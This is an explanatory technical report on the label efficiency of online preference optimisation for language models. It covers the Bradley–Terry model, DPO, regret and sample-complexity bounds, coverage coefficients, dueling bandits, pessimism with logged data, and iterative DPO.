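# Statistical efficiency of online preference optimisation: the results, their assumptions and the comparison with logged preferences

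## The learning problem and how its efficiency is measured

Online preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses that the model generates during training. The model writes two responses to a prompt, a person or another model labels one as better, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write responses like the better one. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a model trained on raw text into an assistant. The method's statistical efficiency is the number of labels the algorithm needs before the model comes close to the best it could be. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and a model can write far more text than people can judge, so this number often determines whether a method is affordable.

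Theorists have proved upper and lower bounds on the number of labels needed for learning. These bounds hold only under assumptions, several of which are part of the problem's definition.

### Comparisons, rewards and the objective

A prompt x comes from a fixed distribution. A policy π gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses y. Here the policy is a language model, and π(y | x) is the product of the probabilities it gives to the successive tokens of y. Most of the theory treats the whole response as a single action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context, acts once and gets feedback on that act alone. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) defend this simplification in *The Importance of Online Data* by arguing that adding a token to a text has no random consequences. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a model that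 has already learned from written examples.

Labels enter through the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden numerical reward r(x,y) and that y beats y′ with probability

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. The better response wins 73% of the time when the gap in reward is 1 and 88% when it is 2. With a gap of 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. These probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so adding a bonus that depends only on the prompt doesn't change them. The model also rules out cycles, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. R_max is the largest difference between the rewards of two responses.

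The learner tries to maximise the KL-regularised objective

J_β(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from π and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the same draws. This divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that π_ref seldom writes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual reasons for the penalty: it holds the model near the text on which reward estimates are accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. A large β keeps the policy close to π_ref. A small β lets it move far away, and Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, concentrate on that case because only there can training produce responses that are really new.

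The maximiser has a closed form, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J_β(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) ).

The denominator becomes a probability distribution after division by its own sum, Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β). Write π⋆ for that distribution:

π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective is then J_β(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π⋆ is the unique best policy, and any other policy π falls short of it by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The policy π⋆ is called an exponential tilt of π_ref. Raising a response's reward by one unit multiplies its odds relative to any other response by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

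For a language model nobody can compute Z, because it sums over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms gives

r(x,y) = β log(π⋆(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference log Z(x) cancels. The probability of a label therefore depends on π⋆ and π_ref and on nothing else. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) puts a candidate policy π in the place of π⋆ and picks the candidate under which the observed labels are most likely. With y⁺ for the winner of a pair and y⁻ for the loser, it minimises

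L(π) = −Σ log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)) )

over a policy class Π, the set of policies that the model can represent. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward. No separate reward model is necessary, and neither is sampling during training.

Statistically, DPO is ordinary maximum likelihood with rewards written in terms of policies. The well-understood guarantees for maximum likelihood cover the accuracy of predicted labels on pairs like those in the data. On pairs unlike those in the data, the fitted policy can be as wrong as its class allows, and much of the theory is about controlling this error.

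### Three arrangements that go by two names

Authors use "online" and "offline" for three different arrangements, and a theorem about one of them can look as if it applied to another.

In the simplest setting, the learner receives only n labelled pairs, typically drawn from π_ref. The original DPO works this way. Everyone calls this setting offline, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) analyses it under that name.

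Classical RLHF starts from the same logged labels but fits a reward model to them. The policy then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) updates the policy to raise the score. Song and colleagues call this online because the policy keeps generating text, and they leave fresh labels to future work. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), a Google DeepMind study, also emphasises sampling and reports a clear advantage for online methods. However, no new preference labels are collected. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) invoke the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory under which no processing of a dataset can add information about its source. Fitting a reward model can therefore lose information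 about preferences, and sampling from the policy cannot create any. They also prove that classical RLHF and DPO return the same policy when the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards and the optimisation is exact. The advantage found in experiments must then come from a departure from those conditions. Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a simple reward model is easier to learn than a good policy.

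In online preference optimisation, a prompt arrives at each round t, the learner draws two responses, a labeller compares them, and the learner computes its next policy from everything collected so far. The labeller can be a person or another model, as in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The theorems assume that either kind of labeller gives labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Few real systems update after every label, and Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) note in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that algorithms that gather a batch between updates are, strictly speaking, only partially online.

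This report is mainly about the efficiency of "online" learning, which from here on means learning from new labels on new text. "On-policy" means only that the policy being trained generates the responses, regardless of who or what scores them. Classical RLHF is on-policy but not online, and an online learner may not be fully on-policy, since it may draw one response of each pair from π_ref.

### Sample complexity and regret

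A learner that returns a policy π̂ succeeds at accuracy ε if J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π̂) ≤ ε. The sample complexity is the number of labels that suffices for this, with probability at least 1 − δ, on every problem that satisfies the stated assumptions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) frames it as a contest between the best algorithm and the worst problem. Proving an upper bound requires only one algorithm that achieves it, while a lower bound must hold for every algorithm.

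The measure varies slightly between papers. Huang and colleagues drop the KL term and compare expected reward alone. Kim and colleagues require π̂ to be close to π⋆ as a distribution, which they regard as stricter because a policy can earn a high reward while producing very little variety.

Regret counts the losses made along the way:

Reg(T) = Σ_{t=1..T} ( J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π_t) ).

Regret suits a system whose users read the experimental responses. Dividing a regret bound by T gives a bound on sample complexity. The best of the T policies is at least as good as their average, so it is within Reg(T)/T of the optimum. Xie and colleagues return this policy and suggest finding it with validation data. Alternatively, one can pick a round at random for each prompt and answer with that round's policy. Because J_β is concave, this mixture does no worse than the average.

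If regret grows like C√T, the error after T rounds is C/√T, so C²/ε² rounds suffice for an error of ε. With C = 10, an error of 0.1 takes 10,000 rounds and an error of 0.05 takes 40,000. If regret grows more slowly, fewer rounds are needed when ε is small. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives a regret bound of order K(log T)²/β for K possible actions, with a matching lower bound. This corresponds to about K/(βε) rounds, up to logarithms, so halving ε roughly doubles the number of rounds instead of quadrupling it. The learner in that result observes rewards directly, which is easier than learning from comparisons.

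A regret bound can be converted into a sample complexity bound, but not the reverse. A learner may spend thousands of rounds on very poor responses because they are informative and still finish with an excellent policy, in which case its sample complexity is low but its regret is high.

### Realizability and the size of the policy class

Almost every guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that Π contains π⋆. By the tilt formula, this requires some policy in Π to have an implicit reward equal to the true reward up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. For example, Kim and colleagues study policies proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(θ·φ(x,y)), where φ is a fixed list of numerical features and θ is a vector of weights to learn. In their setting, realizability means that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. When this fails, their bounds include an extra error term.

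The quantity log|Π| in these bounds comes from a simple count of ways to be misled. Take a finite class and n independent labelled pairs, and consider a wrong candidate whose predicted label probabilities lie at squared Hellinger distance h² from the true ones. (Hellinger distance is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, here averaged over the pairs in the data.) Maximum likelihood can select this candidate only if the observed labels happen to be at least as likely under it as under the truth. For a single label the expected square root of the likelihood ratio is 1 − h²/2, so over n independent labels the probability of such an accident is at most e^(−nh²/2). With |Π| candidates, the probability that any of those at distance h or more wins is at most |Π| · e^(−nh²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives

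h² = 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

Each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong one to fit the labels by accident, but that chance shrinks exponentially with the number of labels n, so a class ten times as large needs only a fixed number of extra labels. The argument needs adjusting for online data, because earlier labels influence which responses the learner generates later. Foster and Rakhlin show that a Bayesian average over the class keeps the same logarithmic dependence on class size. Its total expected error over all T rounds, measured in KL divergence, is at most log|Π|, however the inputs were chosen.

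A language model with seven billion parameters at 16 bits each has so many possible settings that log|Π| could reach about 78 billion, and nobody will collect that many comparisons. Theorists use log|Π| as a placeholder for the capacity of the class, and Foster and Rakhlin point to finer measures, such as covering numbers, that replace it when the class is infinite. The bound on h² is still informative because it does not contain the number of possible responses, which is 10^470.

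A sample complexity counts as efficient if it is polynomial in 1/ε, log|Π| and the other problem parameters. An exponential one offers no practical assurance. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* tabulates earlier results, including a bound for preference labels with the factor e^(2/β). That factor is 7.4 at β = 1, about 485 million at β = 0.1, and over 10^17 at β = 0.05. These are worst-case figures, and an algorithm with an exponential guarantee may still do well on ordinary problems, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. The Bradley–Terry model introduces another exponential dependence, on R_max. At a reward gap of 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, so distinguishing that gap from a gap of 12 takes a great many labels.

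### Coverage

Accuracy on the pairs in the data is useful only if it extends to the responses that a new policy π will generate. If a response is C times as likely under π as under the data distribution, a prediction error on it can count C times as much under π as it did in the data. Coverage coefficients measure this increase.

For data drawn from π_ref, the single-policy concentrability of a policy π is

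C^π = max over x and y of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x).

Huang and colleagues mostly use a milder version, the average of the same ratio over responses drawn from π, which never exceeds the maximum. A guarantee based on single-policy concentrability depends only on C^π for the target policy, normally π⋆. Algorithms usually get such a guarantee through pessimism, that is, by assuming the least favourable hypothesis that still fits the data. All-policy concentrability is the largest C^π over all π in Π. Algorithms that maximise their estimated rewards without pessimism generally need it to be small, because they may output any policy in Π. Song and colleagues call the same requirement global coverage, and they define an intermediate condition that applies only to policies within a given KL divergence of π_ref.

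Both coefficients take the data as given. An online learner produces its own data, so a property of the class is more to the point. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, introduced coverability, the all-policy concentrability under the best data distribution that anyone could choose. For a single prompt,

C_cov(Π) = min over μ of max over π in Π and y of π(y)/μ(y),

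where μ ranges over all distributions on responses. The definition looks awkward to compute, but the same paper proves that it equals a plain sum:

C_cov(Π) = Σ_y m(y), where m(y) is the highest probability that any policy in Π gives to y.

The proof is short. If every ratio is at most C, then m(y) ≤ C·μ(y) for each y, and summing over y gives Σ m(y) ≤ C. Choosing μ proportional to m attains this bound. (With many prompts, μ is a distribution over prompt–response pairs and the sum becomes an average over prompts.) Coverability is therefore at most the number of responses and at most the number of policies. It is also a lower bound on all-policy concentrability for every data distribution, as *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

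A version of coverability defined for π⋆ alone would place no restriction on the problem, since μ = π⋆ always covers π⋆ with a ratio of 1. Accordingly, the 2022 paper by Xie and colleagues proves that the existence of a distribution with good single-policy coverage is not enough to make online learning efficient.

Two small problems, each with one prompt, show how far the coefficients can differ. In both, Π includes every policy that always gives the same response, and the policy to match always gives the best response.

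| | Two responses; π_ref gives the best one probability 1/1,000,000 | K responses; π_ref gives the best one probability 1/2 and splits the rest evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy concentrability | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| All-policy concentrability | 1,000,000 | 2(K − 1) |
| Coverability | 2 | K |

With two responses, the ratio for the best one is one million, because π_ref produces it with probability one in a million. Coverability is at most 2, because it adds two probabilities that are each at most 1, and a fifty-fifty data distribution attains this bound. Only about one logged pair in 500,000 compares the two responses with each other, and the other pairs carry no information about which is better. If the reward gap is 1, a majority vote over 29 direct comparisons identifies the better response with at least 95% confidence. A learner that can request those comparisons needs 29 labels, while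 a logged dataset would need about 14.5 million pairs to contain as many. The learner gets this saving only if it tries a response that π_ref almost never produces. An online learner whose policy stays close to π_ref needs about as many pairs as the logged dataset, and Xie and colleagues show this with a two-response problem of the same form.

The figure of a million also depends on weak regularisation. The ratio π⋆(y)/π_ref(y) equals e^(r(y)/β)/Z, which is at most e^(R_max/β). In the two-response problem with a reward gap of 5β, the tilted optimum π⋆ produces the best response only about once in 6,700 attempts, and its concentrability is 148. At a gap of 20β, it produces that response 99.8% of the time, and the concentrability is 998,000. A bound that is polynomial in concentrability can therefore contain an implicit factor that is exponential in 1/β.

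The ranking reverses in the problem with K responses, where a pessimistic learner with logged pairs can need fewer labels than an optimistic online learner. Let K be 1,000, let the best response lead every other by a reward of 1, and take 1,000 logged pairs. About 500 of them match the best response against some other, so its win rate is well estimated. Each of the other 999 appears about once, and the worse response wins roughly 134 of those 500 matches by chance. A learner that relies on raw win rates will therefore find dozens of inferior responses that have never lost. A pessimistic learner credits each response with the lowest reward consistent with the labels, so it chooses the one that has won hundreds of times, which is why a concentrability of 2 describes its task well. An optimistic online learner acts on the most favourable hypothesis that fits the data, so it tries each unfamiliar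 response before ruling it out, which takes on the order of K labels. An online learner can always sample from π_ref instead and apply the pessimistic method to the result, so being able to request new labels never raises the number that a problem requires. The guarantee for an optimistic algorithm can still be weaker than the guarantee for a pessimistic one on logged data.

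## The first guarantees, 2009 to 2023

Learning from requested comparisons began as a problem about search engines. An engine can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page and record which method's links the user clicks. The clicks show which method the user prefers, but not how good either is. In 2009 Yue, Broder and colleagues turned this into a general learning problem in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*.

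### Dueling bandits

The learner has K options, here the possible responses to one prompt. In each round it picks two and sees which wins. The best response beats a response y with probability 1/2 + Δ(y), where Δ(y) is called the margin. A round that compares y and y′ adds Δ(y) + Δ(y′) to the regret. The learner may also pick the same response twice, and doing so with the best response adds no regret but gives no information. This regret measures lost win probability instead of lost reward, but under the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards the two stay within a constant factor of each other.

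Yue and colleagues assume that the responses have a fixed order, and they impose two conditions on any three responses A, B and C ranked in that order. A must beat C by at least the larger of the margins of A over B and of B over C, and by no more than the sum of those margins. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions. Real judgements may not: according to *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015), the first condition fails in many practical settings. (A later section deals with preferences that no reward explains.)

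Their algorithm, Interleaved Filter, keeps one response as champion and compares it with all remaining rivals in rotation. A rival leaves once the record shows with high confidence that it is worse. If a rival proves better, it becomes the new champion, and in the improved version every rival with a losing record against the old champion leaves too. Detecting a margin of Δ takes on the order of log(T)/Δ² comparisons, just as it takes that many tosses to detect a small bias in a coin. Each comparison costs about Δ, so a match adds about log(T)/Δ to the regret. The expected number of matches is proportional to K. The total is therefore of order

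(K/Δ) · log T,

where Δ now stands for the margin between the best response and the second best. Yue and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Older tournament methods find the best response with about K/Δ² comparisons. But their regret can be far higher, because they may use most of those comparisons to separate two poor responses that are almost tied.

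The bound grows without limit as Δ shrinks, even though a tiny margin hardly matters. If every inferior response trails the best one by the same Δ, the regret is also at most 2ΔT. The two bounds are roughly equal when Δ is about √(K log(T)/T), where both are of order √(KT log T). Most later results have this √T form.

A rate proportional to K is useless for a language model, where K is astronomically large. The learner needs some structure that lets it learn about other responses from a comparison of two. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, describe each ranking method by d weights and assume that its hidden quality is a concave function of those weights. Their algorithm changes the current weights slightly in a random direction, compares the two versions, and takes a step in that direction if the new version wins.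 Its regret is of order √d · T^(3/4), so reaching an error of ε takes about d²/ε⁴ rounds, and halving the error takes sixteen times as many.

This method is easy to run. Yue and Joachims tested it on a web search engine with 367 weights, using simulated users. On artificial problems, it performed about as well as a method given exact win probabilities instead of single wins and losses. It resembles present-day training more than any other early algorithm does, but its guarantee doesn't apply to language models, because the quality of a model's responses is not a concave function of its weights.

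### Linear rewards and optimism

Most of the later theory assumes a linear reward, r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y), with d fixed features φ and unknown weights θ. The learner then has d numbers to estimate, however many responses there are. In a language model, φ could be the output of the last hidden layer, held fixed.

Maximum likelihood gives an estimate θ̂ from the labels collected so far. To see how far it can be from the truth, write z = φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′) for the feature difference of a compared pair and collect the differences in the matrix

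V = λI + Σ z zᵀ,

where λ is a small positive constant. With high probability the true θ lies in the confidence set

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ≤ ρ², with ρ of order κ√(d log T).

The factor κ is one divided by the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences. If σ is nearly flat anywhere in that range, κ is large, because labels there give little information about the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, κ = e^(R_max) + 2 + e^(−R_max), which is about 5 for a reward range of 1 and about 22,000 for a range of 10.

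For a new pair with difference z, all the weights in the set give a reward gap within ρ·w(z) of the estimated one, where w(z) = √(zᵀV⁻¹z). When z has length 1, w(z) is at most 1/√N if the learner has made N comparisons with that same difference, and 1/√λ if it has never made a comparison in that direction.

Optimism uses this set to decide what to try. Let J(π) be the expected reward of a policy (the early papers have no KL term) and U(π) the highest expected reward that any θ in the set gives it. An optimistic learner plays the policy π_t with the largest U. Its loss in that round splits into three parts:

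J(π⋆) − J(π_t) = [J(π⋆) − U(π⋆)] + [U(π⋆) − U(π_t)] + [U(π_t) − J(π_t)].

The first bracket is at most zero because the set contains the true θ, and the second is at most zero because the learner chose the policy with the largest U. The third is the learner's uncertainty about the policy it just played. A round can therefore add much regret only if the learner knew little about that policy, and in that case the new label is informative.

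The last step is to bound the total uncertainty. Each comparison multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + w(z)². After T comparisons of bounded features, the logarithm of the determinant has grown by at most about d log T, so the squared widths w(z)² add up to at most about 2d log T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the widths add up to at most √(2dT log T). Multiplying by ρ gives a regret of order κd√T, up to logarithms, and a sample complexity of order κ²d²/ε², neither of which involves the number of responses.

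Preference labels reveal only differences in reward, so a learner that uses them has to estimate uncertainty for pairs of policies. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) showed how to do this for a more general problem.

### Comparing whole trajectories

In reinforcement learning proper, the learner takes H actions in a row, each leading to a new state, and the sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and a trajectory is a complete response. A labeller compares two trajectories and gives no feedback on individual steps.

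Pacchiano and colleagues assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward is linear in d features of the whole trajectory, so it need not be a sum over steps. Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and drops one only if another policy's estimated reward exceeds its own by more than the uncertainty about that pair. It then plays the two candidates whose difference in reward is most uncertain. With high probability, π⋆ is never dropped. Each candidate's shortfall relative to π⋆ is at most twice the uncertainty about the two, and that uncertainty is no larger than the uncertainty about the pair played. The determinant argument therefore gives regret of order d√T, with further factors for κ and for the size of the features and weights. Known lower bounds for linear bandits are also of order d√T.

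This result assumes that the learner knows how actions change the state, as it does when an action adds a token to a text. Under this assumption, the bound contains neither the number of states nor the number of actions. Pacchiano and colleagues prove a second bound, which grows with both numbers, for a learner that must also discover the transitions. Neither algorithm is practical, because in each round the learner must search all history-dependent policies, of which there are more than exponentially many.

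Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, drop the linear reward. They assume only that the true win probabilities and the true transitions belong to known classes of functions, and that some policy wins at least half the time against every other. They measure the difficulty of a class by its eluder dimension. Take a sequence of trajectory pairs and call a pair new if two functions in the class nearly agree on all earlier pairs but differ noticeably on this one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is new, so it limits how often the data can surprise the learner. With E for the eluder dimension of the class of win probabilities and N for the number of functions needed to approximate that class, the regret due to preferences is of order

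√(E · T · log N).

Unknown transitions add a similar term with an extra factor of H. In the linear case, both terms match a lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor of √H.

The guarantee is useful only when E is small, which limits its generality. When win probabilities are linear in d features, E is about d. When they are a logistic function of a linear reward, the bound on E is multiplied by the square of the ratio between the function's steepest and flattest slopes. For a reward range of 10, the ratio is about 5,500 and its square about 30 million. If the class allows the rewards of different responses to be unrelated, E is at least on the order of the number of responses, so the guarantee is again useless for text. Chen and colleagues also say that their algorithm is computationally inefficient. Like the method of Pacchiano and colleagues, it compares every pair of policies,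 and it must also find the most uncertain pair.

### Two attempts at an algorithm that runs

By 2023 computation was an obstacle as well as the number of labels. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, describe the earlier algorithms with regret guarantees as computationally intractable even for problems small enough to list every state and action in a table.

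Wang, Liu and Jin took the more direct way out in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023). They convert preferences into rewards and pass these to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The conversion relies on comparing new trajectories with a fixed one. If a trajectory τ beats the fixed trajectory τ₀ with probability p, the Bradley–Terry model gives

r(τ) − r(τ₀) = log( p/(1 − p) ).

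The reward of τ₀ shifts every result by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The difficulty is estimating p. With m comparisons, the standard error of the estimated reward is about 1/√(m·p(1 − p)). For a standard error of 0.1, the learner needs about 400 comparisons if the two trajectories are equally good, 15,000 if their rewards differ by 5, and 2.2 million if they differ by 10. A reward model that shares information between trajectories avoids repeating all these comparisons for each one, but the labels are still less informative where σ is flat.

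Wu and Sun note that the reduction can be computationally efficient if the underlying algorithm is, and that its guarantee covers sample complexity, not regret. For language models, the difficulty shifts to the underlying algorithm. This is usually PPO, and Wu and Sun point out that work on RLHF often ignores whether PPO explores enough.

Wu and Sun's approach replaces the optimistic search with random noise. It estimates θ by maximum likelihood, adds Gaussian noise whose spread matches the confidence set, and computes the best policy for the noisy reward. The noise makes the estimate optimistic with constant probability, which is enough for the regret proof. Since the noisy reward is still a sum over steps, the learner can plan backwards from the last step by standard dynamic programming. It then compares a trajectory from the new policy with one from the previous round's policy. Wu and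 Sun also recommend this comparison in practice, because two samples from the same policy become more alike as the policy becomes more deterministic, and comparing them then gives little information.

The learner requests a label only if reward vectors drawn at random from the noise distribution disagree about the pair by more than a threshold η. Ignoring everything except the number of rounds T, a threshold of T^(−b), with b between 0 and 1/2, gives regret of order T^(1−b) and uses about T^(2b) labels. By an earlier lower bound for dueling bandits, no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off between regret and labels. Over a million rounds, b = 1/2 gives regret of order 1,000 and requires a label in every round, while b = 1/4 gives regret of order 32,000 and requires about 1,000 labels. The average error ε is T^(−b), so the number of labels is about 1/ε² whatever the value of b. Skipping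 labels therefore helps a system that will keep running anyway, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy.

For the Bradley–Terry model the algorithm runs in time polynomial in d, H and the number of actions. Its regret bound is much larger than the earlier ones. The leading term is of order

d³ H^(5/2) √(κ + B²) · √T,

where B limits the length of θ. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, κ grows like e^H, which for 100 tokens is about 10^43.

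The assumptions rule out text generation in any case. Wu and Sun require a linear Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state is the inner product φ(s,a)·μ(s′) of d known features and d unknown numbers. When a model writes text, every combination of a prefix and a next token leads to a different state. The rows of the transition matrix are therefore linearly independent, so d must be at least the number of combinations. Treating the whole response as one action removes the transitions, but the running time then grows with the number of possible responses.

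Wu and Sun also give a Thompson sampling algorithm for nonlinear classes. It draws a reward model and a transition model from the posterior distribution given the data and acts as if they were true. Its guarantee holds on average over a known prior and requires sampling from the posterior, which is possible only approximately for a large neural network.

### Logged preferences and pessimism

A learner with logged data can use the same confidence set, but it has to choose its policy pessimistically rather than optimistically. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) show why in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, using an example with one prompt, four responses and a linear reward whose true weights are θ = (−1, 0.1).

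| Response | Features | True reward | Logged comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1 with B |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with A, one with C |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | one with B |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

Only the single comparison of B with C gives information about the first weight. B's reward is lower by 1, but B still wins that comparison 27% of the time. When B wins, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a large positive weight, and the greedy policy for the estimated reward picks A, whose reward is 1 lower than D's. Adding more logged pairs doesn't help, because B is still compared with C only once. With many logged pairs the expected loss is about 0.27, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

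A pessimistic learner measures rewards relative to C and gives each response the lowest reward that any θ in the confidence set allows. If the set contains the true θ, A scores at most −0.9 and B at most −1, while C scores exactly 0. The learner therefore rejects A and B even after the misleading label. D never appears in the data, but its reward exceeds C's by the second weight, which is also the difference between A's reward and B's. The log contains n − 1 comparisons of A with B, so the learner can estimate that weight. As n grows, D's score approaches 0.1 and the learner chooses it. The data do not cover D by the density ratios of the previous section, but with a linear reward they only need to cover the direction in feature space that separates D from C.

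The proof mirrors the one for optimism. Let L(π) be the lowest expected reward of π, relative to the reference response, over the confidence set, and measure J relative to the same response. Let π̂ be the policy with the largest L. Then

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = [J(π⋆) − L(π⋆)] + [L(π⋆) − L(π̂)] + [L(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The second bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximises L, and the third is at most zero because the set contains the true θ. This leaves only the uncertainty about π⋆. A greedy learner uses the plain estimate in place of L, so the third bracket becomes the estimation error on the chosen policy, and a policy is more likely to be chosen if the estimate overstates its value. Uncertainty about the chosen policy also remains under optimism, but an online learner can then request a label on that policy.

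For the pessimistic policy, Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ c · κ · Λ · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where c is a constant. The coverage term is Λ = ‖Σ^(−1/2)(E[φ(x,π⋆(x))] − v)‖, in which Σ is the average of z zᵀ over the logged pairs and v is a reference vector that the learner may choose. In the example v is the feature vector of C, and Λ is about 1 for D and about √n for A. The theorem assumes that the features are fixed and known, that the true reward is exactly linear in them with bounded weights, and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. In this form it also needs Σ to be invertible, though a version with a small correction does not. A matching lower bound of order Λ√(d/n) shows that no method can do better in general, apart from the factor κ.

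These assumptions are close to a common way of building reward models, in which developers replace the last layer of a language model with a linear one. But the bound can be too loose to be useful. According to Wu and Sun, the human feedback used for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, amounted to about 30,000 instances. With that many pairs, 4,096 features and a reward range of 2, κ√(d/n) is about 3.5. Even with c and Λ equal to 1, the bound would then exceed the maximum possible loss.

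InstructGPT's labellers ranked several responses at a time, and its developers split each ranking into pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that splitting rankings this way is sound, although maximum likelihood on the full rankings uses the same labels more efficiently when there are many of them. Their results for neural networks are weaker. Their bound for nonlinear rewards contains an error that doesn't shrink as n grows, and they concede that the pessimistic algorithm may not be directly implementable. They suggest that penalties for moving away from the original policy, such as the one in InstructGPT, may serve as a substitute.

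Zhan and colleagues extended pessimism to general reward classes in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Consider a finite class of M reward functions, one of them true, and n pairs drawn from π_ref. By the counting argument of the previous section, the functions that fit the labels about as well as the best one predict win probabilities with a squared error of order log(M/δ)/n. Dividing a probability error by the smallest slope of σ turns it into a reward error, which costs a factor κ. Moving from the data to π⋆ multiplies the squared error by at most the single-policy concentrability C^π⋆. A policy that maximises its worst-case reward over the remaining functions, measured relative to π_ref, therefore loses at most about

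κ · √( C^π⋆ · log(M/δ) / n ).

The number of labels is then of order κ² · C^π⋆ · log(M/δ)/ε², without assuming a linear reward or all-policy coverage. The obstacle is again computation, because the learner must find the worst reward function that fits the data for every policy it considers, then choose the policy whose worst case is best. Wu and Sun count the work of Zhan and colleagues among the methods that are intractable even for small tabular problems. χPO obtained a pessimistic guarantee from a small change to the DPO loss only in 2024.

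### The position at the end of 2023

For linear rewards, the online and offline guarantees were by then similar. An optimistic online learner needs about κ²d²/ε² labels, and a pessimistic offline learner needs about κ²dΛ²/ε². Λ can be arbitrarily large when the pairs are badly chosen, but a classical theorem on the design of experiments shows that a good choice brings Λ² down to at most d, which makes the two numbers equal. An online learner therefore needs about as many labels as an offline learner whose data were chosen almost perfectly in advance, without anyone having to choose the data.

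Both guarantees are polynomial in the dimension and in 1/ε but exponential in the reward range, through κ. Both concern expected reward without the KL penalty that developers use, and they hold only for linear models or for procedures that nobody can run on a language model. DPO, published the same year, was easy to run on a language model, but Rafailov and colleagues proved no bound on the number of labels it needs.

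## Collecting new labels without deliberate exploration, December 2023 to May 2024

DPO needs only labelled pairs, and its loss takes the same form wherever the pairs come from. The obvious way to adapt it to online training was to run it repeatedly and collect new labels between runs.

### Online and iterative DPO

Online DPO starts from π_1 = π_ref and an empty dataset. In the form Xie and colleagues analyse, the learner draws both responses in round t from its current policy π_t. After the pair is labelled, the learner computes π_{t+1} by minimising the DPO loss over all pairs collected so far, keeping π_ref fixed.

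Iterative DPO draws a large batch of pairs from each policy instead of a single pair, so it refits less often.

Working systems depart from this in some ways. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the method of Guo and colleagues as minimising the loss at each step only on pairs just drawn from the current model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version that draws several responses per prompt, scores them with a reward model, and trains on the highest-scoring against the lowest-scoring. If that reward model stays fixed, the method is on-policy but not online, and *D2PO* (2024) warns that the scores may become less reliable as the policy changes.

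Some versions also replace π_ref with the latest policy after each round. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) points out that this changes the objective, and keeps π_ref fixed. If every round uses the same reward and the same β, the policy after k rounds is proportional to π_ref · e^(kr/β), which is the optimum for a penalty of β/k. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 therefore give the same policy as training once with β = 0.01.

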